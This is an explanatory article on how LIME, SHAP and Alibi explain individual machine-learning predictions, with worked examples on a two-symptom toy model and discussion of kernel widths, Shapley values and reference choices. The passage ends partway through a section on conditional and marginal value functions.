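# Alibi, LIME and SHAP: how three tools explain individual machine-learning predictions, and where they mislead

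## What are LIME, SHAP and Alibi, and what does each set out to explain?

LIME, SHAP and Alibi are Python tools for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. A machine-learning model is a program trained on past cases. It takes in the features of a new case, such as an applicant's income or a patient's symptoms, and returns a prediction, which may be a class, a probability or some other number. The most accurate models often combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, and even an expert who inspects them all cannot tell why the model made a particular prediction. The three tools explain models that have already been trained, mostly one prediction at a time.

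Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan. The applicant wants to know why the model made that particular prediction, and so might the loan officer who has to defend the refusal or an engineer who suspects a fault. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, uses the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. The explanation is a short list of weighted symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor who knows a great deal about flu but nothing about the model can check this list against her medical knowledge before she acts.

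Such a list can also expose faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the outcome the model had to predict. A model can score well on that dataset by using the ID, because the validation data contain the same correlation, and then fail on new patients. This problem is hard to miss in an explanation that lists "patient ID" near the top, though it is difficult to detect from raw predictions.

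### A model with two symptoms

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, uses a toy model that takes two features, fever and cough, and returns a sickness score. Readers can try each method on it by hand.

| Fever | Cough | Sickness score |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2 |
| yes | no | 5 |
| no | yes | 5 |
| no | no | 0 |

The patient has both symptoms, so the score is 2. Writing $F$ and $C$ for fever and cough, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, the whole model is

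$$f(F, C) = 5F + 5C - 8FC.$$

Lundberg and Lee used this medically absurd formula to ask people how they would divide the credit for a score between two symptoms. The last term makes the division awkward, because fever raises the score from 0 to 5 in a patient without a cough but lowers it from 5 to 2 in a patient with one. Whether fever raised a patient's score therefore depends on the comparison, and an explanation method needs some rule to settle the question.

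The toy model is also useful because it has only four possible inputs, so anyone can compare an explanation with the model's output for every one. A model with fifty yes-or-no features has more than a quadrillion possible inputs.

### The vocabulary

All three tools produce *post-hoc explanations*, which account for a trained model's output without changing the model. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguishes this approach from using models that are interpretable by design. A decision tree with three questions, for example, needs no separate explanation. Lundberg and Lee likewise observe that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a simpler model to stand in for it.

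A stand-in can behave differently from the model it stands in for. *Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, and an explanation can look sensible without having it. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model. They ask only that it match the model's behaviour near the case being explained.

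A *local explanation* covers one prediction, and a *global* one describes the model as a whole. The two can differ and both be correct. For example, income might be the feature that moves a bank's model most across all applicants but hardly matter for one applicant with a recent default. People also combine local explanations into global ones. *shap 0.51.0* (Lundberg, 2026), which describes the current SHAP release from March 2026, does this by averaging the size of each feature's contribution over many predictions.

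Explanation methods differ in how much access to the model they need. With *black-box access*, a method can only send the model inputs and receive outputs. With *white-box access*, it can also read the model's internals, such as the branches of a decision tree or the gradients of a neural network (how fast the output changes as each input changes). Seldon's *Introduction* to the Alibi documentation distinguishes this use of "black box", which describes what the explanation method requires, from the usual one in machine learning, which describes a model too complicated for people to interpret. A tiny decision tree that can only be queried through a web interface is a black box in the first sense but not the second.

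Black-box methods need only a prediction function, according to Alibi's *Algorithm overview*, and that function could be the endpoint of a model already running in production. White-box methods are typically faster, as Seldon notes, because they can use the model's internals. Three of the black-box methods in Alibi also require training data when the input is a table of features, according to the table of methods in *Alibi Explain* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2021). A refused loan applicant has neither that data nor, usually, the right to query the model a few thousand times, so in practice the person who runs these tools more often works for the bank.

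We can learn about a model from its outputs alone by sending it altered copies of an input, called *perturbations*, and seeing how the output changes. For example, removing the cough from the patient's record changes the score from 2 to 5. It is harder to imagine removing an income, since most models do not accept a blank and something has to replace it. Much of the difference between methods is in what they use as the replacement.

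Given many perturbations and the model's output for each, one can fit a *surrogate model*, which is a simple model that imitates the original. LIME's surrogate has to imitate the original only near one input.

What the user finally sees from LIME or SHAP is a *feature attribution*, which gives each input feature a signed number for its share in the prediction. Lundberg and Lee write the common form as

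$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i.$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $z'_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent, $\phi_i$ is the number attributed to feature $i$, and $\phi_0$ is a starting value. For the patient, this is a starting value plus one number for fever and one for cough.

Infinitely many choices of the three numbers add up to the patient's score of 2, but no choice of them reproduces all four rows of the table. For example, a starting value of 0 with 5 for each symptom gets three rows right but gives 10 for the fourth, where the model gives 2. Any attribution for this model therefore leaves something out.

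### A method, a definition and a collection

LIME, SHAP and Alibi are different kinds of tools. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a method for explaining a single prediction. "Model-agnostic" means that it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internal workings. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights show how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin of the University of Washington presented LIME at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2016. Their package, also called lime, came out about five months earlier. The *lime* page on piwheels, a package index, dates its first version to 24 March 2016 and its last to 26 June 2020.

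SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a definition of feature credit together with a family of algorithms for computing it. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, also at the University of Washington, published it in 2017. The definition assigns each feature its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The algorithms compute or estimate that value. Kernel SHAP does so for any model with black-box access, and Tree SHAP does so much faster for models made of decision trees. A SHAP explanation may look odd because the algorithm estimated the Shapley value badly, or because the Shapley value, even when estimated well, is not what the user wanted to know.

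SHAP also has its own Python package, which remains in active development. Lundberg lists its first release as 1 December 2016, some months before the paper, and SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date version 0.52.0 to 28 May 2026.

LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME and five earlier methods all produce explanations of the additive form above, and they describe Kernel SHAP as linear LIME plus Shapley values. The SHAP package's documentation lists LIME among the methods "unified" by SHAP. But Lundberg and Lee also point out that LIME recovers the Shapley values only with settings different from its usual ones, so this unification does not mean that SHAP contains LIME or that the two give the same answer.

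Alibi is a library of many explanation methods, most of them developed by others. It is developed by Seldon, a company that makes software for deploying machine-learning models. The first version listed in piwheels' *alibi* dates from 3 May 2019, and the last stable one, 0.9.6, from 18 April 2024. Janis Klaise, Arnaud Van Looveren and Giovanni Vacanti of Seldon, with Alexandru Coca of the University of Cambridge, described the library in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in June 2021. They say they collected several methods because people want explanations for different purposes, from the data scientist debugging a model to the regulator auditing one. They add that a method used alone can produce uninformative or even misleading explanations.

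Seldon's *Algorithms for monitoring and explaining machine learning models*, the front page of the Alibi library, lists thirteen explanation methods, including Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP but not LIME. For both SHAP algorithms, Alibi wraps the SHAP package, which does the calculation. For someone who wants SHAP values, the choice between Alibi and SHAP is therefore at most a choice of interface. Seldon mentions LIME as an example of an attribution method that lacks some of the mathematical properties it considers desirable. Alibi does include anchors, a later method by the same three people who invented LIME.

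### Three questions about one prediction

The question "Why did the model refuse this loan?" can mean at least three things, and the methods in these tools produce a different kind of explanation for each. The table shows invented answers for an applicant with heavy debts.

| Question | Kind of answer | Possible answer for the refused loan | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did each feature count? | Feature attribution | Debt lowered the probability of approval by 0.30, income lowered it by 0.10, and length of employment raised it by 0.05 | LIME, SHAP |
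| Which features suffice for this outcome? | Anchor | If debt exceeds 40% of income and there is a missed payment, the model refuses at least 95% of the time, whatever the other features are | Anchors, in Alibi |
| What would have to change? | Counterfactual explanation | With debt at 30% of income and no missed payment, the model would have approved | Counterfactual methods, in Alibi |

All three answers could be true of the same model, but the applicant couldn't work out the others from any one of them. The attribution ranks debt first, but it doesn't show how far the debt would have to fall before the model approved, or whether paying it off would be enough. The counterfactual gives the applicant a target, but is of little use to an auditor who wants to know how heavily the model relies on debt.

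An *anchor* is an if-then rule that keeps the prediction the same with high probability, whatever the values of the other features. Seldon confusingly lists anchors under "local necessary features", although the table on the same page correctly describes them as features *sufficient* for the prediction to stay the same. If high debt and a missed payment are sufficient for a refusal, they aren't necessarily required for one, since an applicant with no debts may still be refused for some other reason.

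A *counterfactual explanation* is a nearby altered input that would have received a different prediction. Klaise and colleagues call such inputs synthetic instances, meaning that an algorithm constructs them and they need not describe any real applicant. The input must be nearby to be useful, since it doesn't help a rejected applicant to know that a millionaire with no debts would get the loan.

For the patient with fever and cough, the first question is how much of the score of 2 is due to the fever and how much to the cough. The second is which symptoms must stay fixed for the score to stay at 2. The third is what the smallest change to the symptoms is that would give another score. Attribution methods such as SHAP apply both to models that return a number and to models that sort cases into classes, but Seldon lists anchors and the counterfactual methods for classification only. For those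 methods, the scores 0, 2 and 5 therefore count as three classes, and a move from 2 to 5 is a change of class.

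## How does LIME explain a prediction?

LIME explains the patient's score with two coefficients, one for fever and one for cough. It finds them by switching the symptoms off in different combinations and fitting a linear surrogate to the model's outputs.

### From an input to a list of switches

The numbers a model works with may mean nothing to a person. A text classifier, for example, may turn each word into a long list of numbers. LIME therefore also describes the input as a list $x'$ of ones and zeros, with one entry for each component that a person can recognise. Ribeiro and colleagues call this list the input's interpretable representation. A one means that the component is present, so the list for the original input contains only ones.

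The components of a text are words, and those of an image are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. For a table of numbers, the lime package divides each column into ranges, and each component is the range that contains the value, such as an income between 30,000 and 45,000.

LIME makes a perturbation by changing some of the ones to zeros. The 2016 algorithm randomly picks how many components to keep, then which components. Each new list $z'$ corresponds to an input $z$ that the model can accept, such as the text with some words deleted or the image with some patches greyed out. LIME sends $z$ to the model and records the output $f(z)$. For a classifier, $f(z)$ is the probability of one class, so each class gets its own explanation.

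Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction for general readers, demonstrate the method on a photograph of a tree frog. Google's Inception network ranked "tree frog" first, with "pool table" and "balloon" some way behind. LIME's explanation for "tree frog" was mainly the frog's face. For "pool table", the researchers point to the frog's eyes and hands, which look a little like billiard balls on a green background. LIME can only pick out which patches mattered, so the resemblance to billiard balls is a human guess about why they did.

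### Weighting the samples and fitting the surrogate

To keep the surrogate local, LIME gives each perturbation a weight that depends on how closely it resembles the original input. The weight comes from an exponential kernel:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

$D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original input $x$ and the perturbation $z$, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A perturbation at distance zero has weight 1, and one at distance $\sigma$ has weight 0.37. When $\sigma$ is small, only the closest perturbations have much weight, while a very large $\sigma$ gives them all about the same weight.

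The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the surrogate that solves

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

$G$ is the family of surrogates under consideration, which could be short decision trees but in practice is linear models. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly a surrogate $g$ imitates the model $f$ near $x$. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ measures how complicated the surrogate is, because a sum of a thousand terms would be no easier to understand than the model. For linear models, the loss is the weighted sum of squared errors over all the perturbations:

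$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2.$$

The model takes the full input $z$, while the surrogate takes only the list of switches $z'$. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for a surrogate with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients and to infinity for any other, so $K$ is a hard limit on the length of the explanation.

Finding the best $K$ components exactly would mean trying every combination, so LIME uses a two-stage approximation. It first runs Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and so pushes many of them to exactly zero. As the penalty relaxes, components enter the model one after another, and LIME keeps $K$ of them. Lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, so LIME discards those values and refits the chosen components by weighted least squares without the penalty.

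LIME's running time depends on the number of perturbations and the speed of the model, not the size of the original dataset. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds, with 5,000 perturbations. Explaining one Inception prediction took about ten minutes.

### The patient's explanation

The patient's record has two components, so there are only four possible lists of switches. Suppose LIME samples all four equally often. The table compares the model's scores with those of two surrogates. The first surrogate weights every row equally. The second weights the patient's own record at 1, each record with one symptom removed at 0.5, and the record with both removed at 0.25.

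| Symptoms left in | Model's score | Surrogate with equal weights | Surrogate with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 2 | 4 | 2.89 |
| Fever only | 5 | 3 | 3.22 |
| Cough only | 5 | 3 | 3.22 |
| Neither | 0 | 2 | 3.56 |

With equal weights, the surrogate has a starting value of 2 and a coefficient of +1 for each symptom. With the other weights, it starts at 3.56 and each coefficient is about −0.33. Fever therefore counts toward a higher score in the first explanation and a lower one in the second, although the model, the patient and the four scores are the same.

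Both surrogates correctly solve their least-squares problems. Fever changes the score by −3 with a cough and by +5 without one, but a linear surrogate has only one coefficient for fever, so it averages the two effects. Equal weights give (−3 + 5)/2 = +1. The second set of weights counts records with a cough twice as heavily as those without, which gives (2 × (−3) + 5)/3 = −0.33. As the kernel narrows further, the coefficient approaches −3, which is fever's effect on this patient's score.

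Along with the coefficients, the lime package returns two values that can warn the user of a poor fit. One is the surrogate's $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for, which is 0.11 for the first surrogate and 0.02 for the second. The other is the surrogate's own prediction for the original input, which would be 4 or 2.89 here, compared with the model's 2.

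### What the package does by default

Most people who use LIME never choose a kernel width themselves. These are the defaults in LIME's documentation:

| | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Column value in the same quarter of the training data | Word, with all its occurrences | Superpixel |
| Samples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Distance | Euclidean | Cosine | Cosine |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 25 | 0.25 |
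| Most components in an explanation | 10 | 10 | 100,000 (in effect, all) |

The package selects components differently from the 2016 algorithm. Lasso is available but isn't the default. If the user asks for six components or fewer, the package adds them one at a time. Otherwise it fits all the components together and keeps those with the largest coefficients. It then fits the final surrogate by ridge regression, which is least squares with a mild penalty on large coefficients. A mathematical analysis of the default code for tables, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), shows that this penalty makes virtually no difference with 5,000 samples and an ordinary kernel width.

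For a table, the package has to turn "income outside this range" into an actual income before it can query the model. It picks one of the column's four ranges at random and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the ends of that range. It samples each column separately, so the samples lose any correlation between columns in the training data, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out. For example, a sample can combine an age of 20 with thirty years of employment. Two applicants whose values fall in the same ranges get the same sampling scheme and the same weights, so their explanations differ only by chance, even if the model gives them different predictions.

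The kernel for tables is wider than one might expect of a local method. The package's source code, in *lime tabular*, takes the square root of the kernel in the 2016 paper, which amounts to $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$. The code measures distance on the switches, so $D^2$ is simply the number of columns in which the sample falls outside the original range. With $k$ such columns out of $d$, and the default width of $0.75\sqrt{d}$, the weight is

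$$\exp\left(-\frac{k}{2 \times 0.75^2 \times d}\right) = \exp\left(-0.89\,\frac{k}{d}\right).$$

A sample that differs from the original in every column still has a weight of 0.41. With four ranges per column, an average sample differs in three quarters of the columns and has a weight of 0.51. These figures are the same for ten columns or a thousand. By default, then, the surrogate for a table describes the model over much of the training data's range, with a moderate preference for inputs like the one in question. (Garreau and von Luxburg write the default width as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, which is about 15% wider than the value in the code.)

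For the patient, the default kernel width is 1.06, and the weights are 1, 0.64 and 0.41. Each symptom gets a coefficient of +0.13. The coefficients reach zero at a width of 0.99 and are negative below it, so a user who narrowed the kernel by a tenth would get coefficients with the opposite sign. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that a coefficient can also be zero at certain widths for other models.

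These figures assume that half the training patients have each symptom. For yes-or-no columns, the package draws each value as often as it occurs in the training data, which also affects the explanation. If only 20% of the training patients had a cough, fever's coefficient would be about +2.8, because most samples would show fever's effect in people without a cough. If 80% had a cough, the coefficient would be about −1.9. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) identify this choice of perturbations as the assumption that defines "local" in LIME, and they want researchers to report it with the result.

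A user can turn off the division into ranges, but the package then centres the samples on the average of the training data rather than on the input, unless the user also changes another setting.

LIME behaves better on simpler models. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that when the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's, and that a column the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero apart from sampling noise. Both results hold for any reasonable kernel width. These guarantees are modest, since a linear model can be explained without LIME, but a method that lacked them would be hard to trust on other models. Garreau and von Luxburg also find artefacts that can mislead when the model is a decision tree or otherwise divides the inputs into boxes.

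### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first checked whether LIME finds the features a model uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, and restricted each model to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words it used. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered over 90% of those words for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

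This is good evidence that LIME can pick a few relevant words out of thousands, but weaker evidence that its coefficients are correct. Both explanations of the patient's score would get full marks on such a test because both include fever and cough, even though their coefficients differ in sign.

A second experiment did depend on the coefficients. The researchers labeled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and labeled a prediction untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. A simulated user then had to identify the trustworthy predictions using only the explanation, by subtracting the coefficients of the untrustworthy words and checking whether the surrogate's prediction changed. Across four kinds of model and both sets of reviews, LIME's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 91.8 to 96.7 out of 100. The best competing method, which approximates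 the whole model at once and then takes the gradient of that approximation, scored between 81.7 and 94.3.

Nobody will read thousands of explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues used a procedure called *submodular pick* to choose which predictions to show people in their experiments. It explains many predictions and gives each component an importance that grows with the size of its coefficients across all of them. It then selects explanations one at a time, choosing the one that adds the most importance in components the user hasn't yet seen. Finding the best possible set is computationally intractable, but this greedy method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. The package's version draws 1,000 candidates by default and returns five.

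The next task was to choose between two classifiers that sort posts from 20 newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, into Christianity and atheism. The collection has a flaw that doesn't show up in accuracy figures. The word "Posting", which comes from the message header, appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are about atheism. The researchers trained one classifier on the original posts and another on posts with many such clues removed. They tested both on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

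| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test data | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on the test data would have chosen the worse classifier. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, with six words for each of six documents. They were good at identifying the classifier that did better on the web pages, and even better when submodular pick chose the documents. Explanations from a cruder method, which deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes, also worked well, though not as well as LIME's. Much of the benefit therefore came from seeing any sensible list of words.

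Other workers helped repair the worse classifier by marking words in the explanations that seemed irrelevant to religion. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the model. Each sequence of three rounds took under 11 minutes of work, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages. The workers had no training in machine learning and had never seen the pages.

The best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier for huskies and wolves. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf was in snow and no husky was, so it learned to label any animal on a snowy or light background a wolf. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The students were asked whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked, both before and after seeing LIME's explanations.

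| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The effect is large for such a small group. But the same students answered the same questions twice, and there was no comparison group that only looked at the photographs again. The fault was also easy to reveal with LIME, because snow fills whole superpixels and students can recognise it without expertise.

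### Where a linear surrogate fails

Superpixels cannot reveal some faults. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the entire image, so greying out patches won't show that the model relies on it. They also acknowledge that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, as it is in the patient's case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They proposed estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the perturbations and showing that estimate to the user, and perhaps using it to choose a different kind of surrogate.

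Many researchers have since tried other surrogates. According to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), the choice of surrogate has been the main focus of work on the LIME framework. A surrogate flexible enough to follow the model may be too complex to understand. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) compared HF-LIME, a variant with a nonlinear surrogate, with the original LIME at the default kernel width. HF-LIME imitated the models more closely, and its errors varied less from case to case. However, it also samples from a tighter neighbourhood, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the nonlinear surrogate.

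Another response is to keep the surrogate linear but force it to agree with the model on the one prediction that the user asked about. LIME doesn't require this. The original input is the first of the package's 5,000 samples, and the surrogate can be far off there if that improves its fit to the rest. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) tested this by training neural networks on 16 public datasets and choosing ten inputs from each. They gave LIME five coefficients and 5,000 samples per explanation. In all 160 cases, the surrogate's output at the original input differed from the model's. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average gap for each dataset ranged from 0.026 to 0.783. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the gap exceeded 1, half the distance between the two classes.

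Koriche and colleagues compared LIME with their own method, which also allows five coefficients but must match the model exactly at the original input. On most of the datasets, LIME was closer to the model on average across the neighbourhood, as expected of a fit without that extra constraint. They also measured how often the model gives a different answer for inputs that the explanation cannot distinguish from the original. On a credit-approval dataset, this happened 4.3% of the time with LIME's explanations and 0.7% with theirs. LIME did worse on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the last, with an error 1.3 times as large in the median case. More samples did not help. On the four datasets where they varied the number, their method did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000.

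Their method is designed to improve the second measure, which partly explains any better score on it. But that measure seems closer to what a refused applicant would want from an explanation, which is that people who match her on the listed points get the same decision.

The same constraint changes the patient's explanation. If the surrogate has to give exactly 2 for a patient with both symptoms, equal weights produce a starting value of 2.67 and a coefficient of −0.33 for each symptom. The weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25 produce a starting value of 4 and coefficients of −1. The coefficients no longer change sign between the two kernels, but their size still triples. The constraint also makes the surrogate fit worse elsewhere. The second surrogate gives a healthy person a score of 4, while the model gives 0.

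Koriche and colleagues note that SHAP also imposes this constraint. But SHAP generally gives every feature some credit, so limiting its explanations to five features would break the match.

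## What does a SHAP value measure?

A SHAP value is one feature's share of the difference between the model's output for a particular input and a base value, which represents the output when we know none of the features. For the patient with fever and cough, the base value and the two SHAP values always add up to the score of 2. The sizes and even the signs of the SHAP values depend on what we assume about the features we don't know.

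### Dividing a payoff

Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule behind SHAP in 1953, for games in which players cooperate and then divide what they earned. If the players join one at a time, each is credited with the amount by which the payoff rises or falls when they join. That amount depends on who has already joined, so the rule averages it over every possible joining order. The average is the player's Shapley value.

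SHAP treats the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. A feature "joins" when we learn its value. To apply the rule we need a *value function* $v$, which gives an output $v(S)$ for every set $S$ of known features. If $N$ is the full set of $M$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

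The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all $M!$ orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$ and $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write out the case of three players. The change has a weight of one third if the player joins first, one third if last, and one sixth for each of the two ways of joining second. The number of terms doubles with each extra feature, so the SHAP library needs special algorithms.

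### The patient's score, worked twice

Suppose first that an unknown symptom counts as absent, so the reference is a person with no symptoms. Then suppose instead that we fill in unknown symptoms from a background population in which half the patients have a fever and half have a cough, independently of each other. The two value functions are:

| Known symptoms | Reference: no symptoms | Reference: background patients |
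|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (0 + 5 + 5 + 2)/4 = 3 |
| Fever | 5 | (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 |
| Cough | 5 | (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 |
| Fever and cough | 2 | 2 |

With two features there are only two orders to average over.

| Order | Fever, no-symptom reference | Cough, no-symptom reference | Fever, background patients | Cough, background patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 5 − 0 = +5 | 2 − 5 = −3 | 3.5 − 3 = +0.5 | 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 |
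| Cough first | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 − 0 = +5 | 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 | 3.5 − 3 = +0.5 |
| SHAP value | **+1** | **+1** | **−0.5** | **−0.5** |

Both explanations add up to the patient's score of 2, since 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 and 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. Fever raises the score in the first explanation, where the baseline is a healthy person who scores 0, but lowers it in the second, where the baseline is the average background patient, who scores 3.

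If the fever went away, the score would rise by 3, which neither number predicts. The SHAP values also describe patients with one symptom poorly. With the no-symptom reference, the additive formula gives such a patient a score of 1, while the model gives 5.

The −0.5 is easier to understand as an average over the four kinds of background patient. Compared with a healthy person, fever gets +1. Compared with someone who has only a cough, it gets −3, since the cough is already there. Compared with either kind of patient with a fever, it gets 0. The average of +1, −3, 0 and 0 is −0.5.

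The SHAP values therefore depend on how common the symptoms are in the background data. If each symptom occurs independently with probability $p$, each has a SHAP value of $(1-p)(1-4p)$, which is positive when $p$ is below 25% and negative when it is above. A hospital and a village clinic could run the same model on the same patient, each with its own patients as background data, and get opposite signs.

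SHAP is designed to explain a prediction relative to a reference. Aas and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a driver's probability of crashing. SHAP explains why one driver's probability differs from the average for all licensed drivers, while LIME explains why it differs from the average for similar drivers.

A user can also choose the reference to suit the question. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest that someone refused a loan would find an explanation more useful if it covered only things she can change. If the reference applicant is her age, age gets no credit, and the whole difference between their predictions is credited to features such as her education. They call the version with a single reference input Baseline Shapley. They admit that the user has the extra work of choosing a reference and interpreting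 the explanation in light of it, and that sometimes no choice is compelling.

The user also has to decide which output to explain. A classifier can return a probability, the logarithm of the odds, or a label such as "accept" or "reject". Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the Shapley values for these three outputs of one model can differ in sign and in which feature is most important. They also found that a feature's Shapley value can depend on the feature's variance in the data as well as its mean.

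### What the uniqueness theorem settles

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values was that no other additive attribution has three properties they consider desirable.

*Local accuracy* means that the base value and the attributions add up to the model's output for the input. LIME's surrogate for the patient lacked this property.

*Missingness* means that a feature missing from the original input gets an attribution of zero. A complete record has no missing features, so this property doesn't constrain its attributions.

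*Consistency* requires that if a feature contributes at least as much in a second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, its attribution is not lower in the second. For example, suppose we change the toy model so that fever alone scores 6 instead of 5. With the no-symptom reference, fever's SHAP value rises from 1 to (6 − 3)/2 = 1.5, and cough's falls from 1 to 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee based their theorem on a 1985 result by Peyton Young, who had also required *symmetry*, meaning that two players who contribute equally to every group must get equal shares. Consistency doesn't imply symmetry, although Lundberg and Lee argued that it does. In the toy model, a method that always adds fever first and cough second, without averaging over both orders, gives fever +5 and cough −3. These add up to 2, and the method is consistent because each attribution is one of the feature's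 contributions, so it can't fall if none of them fall. But the method isn't symmetric, because the two symptoms are interchangeable and get different attributions.

Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample of this kind with three features. Van Batenburg works through the problem in full in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. He also finds that the formula in the 2017 theorem has the wrong weights, although Lundberg and Lee give the correct formula elsewhere in the same paper. In one of his examples, the theorem's formula gives attributions that add up to 1 instead of 2. He then proves a corrected theorem that adds symmetry as a condition and applies both symmetry and consistency only to the features present in the input. Under these conditions, the Shapley value is again the only solution.

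Even the corrected theorem applies only once someone has chosen a value function. Each symptom gets +1 under the no-symptom reference and −0.5 under the background patients, and the theorem provides no reason to prefer either. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the many possible value functions make the uniqueness result meaningless as an argument for any particular version of SHAP. That seems a little strong, since the theorem rules out arbitrary ways of dividing the credit, such as always putting fever first. But it can't justify the numbers a user sees without a separate argument for the value function.

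### Asking people to divide the score

A theorem also can't show that these properties are what people want from an explanation. Lundberg and Lee tested this with the sickness score. They asked 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide the credit for the patient's score, and compared the most common answer with SHAP and LIME. In a second test, 52 people divided money among three men who had earned it together according to their highest score on a quiz. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right and earned $5, which Shapley values divide into $3, $2 and nothing. In both tests, people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods.

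The sickness score is a weak test of Shapley values in particular. The two symptoms are interchangeable and the story suggests a starting point of zero, so anyone who splits 2 equally gets +1 for each symptom. The quiz is a stronger test because an equal split would give each man $1.67, which differs from the Shapley values.

The NIPS 2017 conference accepted the paper and published its peer reviews, in which one reviewer objected that the cases had "been chosen to favor SHAP". The reviewer suggested that people and SHAP might disagree about a unit in an image-recognition network that outputs zero unless it finds a good match to some pattern. When the unit outputs zero, a person might say that no pixel mattered, but SHAP may still give positive credit to pixels that resemble the pattern and negative credit to the rest. The reviewer later accepted the revisions to the paper.

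Lundberg and Lee say the tests assume that a good explanation agrees with those given by people who understand the model. This standard is reasonable for producing numbers that people find natural, but how people divide money or blame is not a fact about the model. The participants already knew everything the toy model does, so their agreement with SHAP cannot show that SHAP would help someone understand an unfamiliar model.

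### Two ways to leave a feature out

Once features are correlated, there are two common ways to average over the unknown ones, and researchers have argued about them since 2019. Write $x_S$ for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the unknown features, which vary across the data. The *conditional* value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr],$$

and the *marginal* one, also called interventional, is

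$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Suppose we know only that a loan applicant is 20 years old. The conditional version averages the model's output over 20-year-olds, who have short employment records. The marginal version keeps the age at 20 but draws the other features from applicants of all ages, so it can include a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment. It can still take all the unknown features from one background applicant, which preserves the correlations among them but not their correlations with age.

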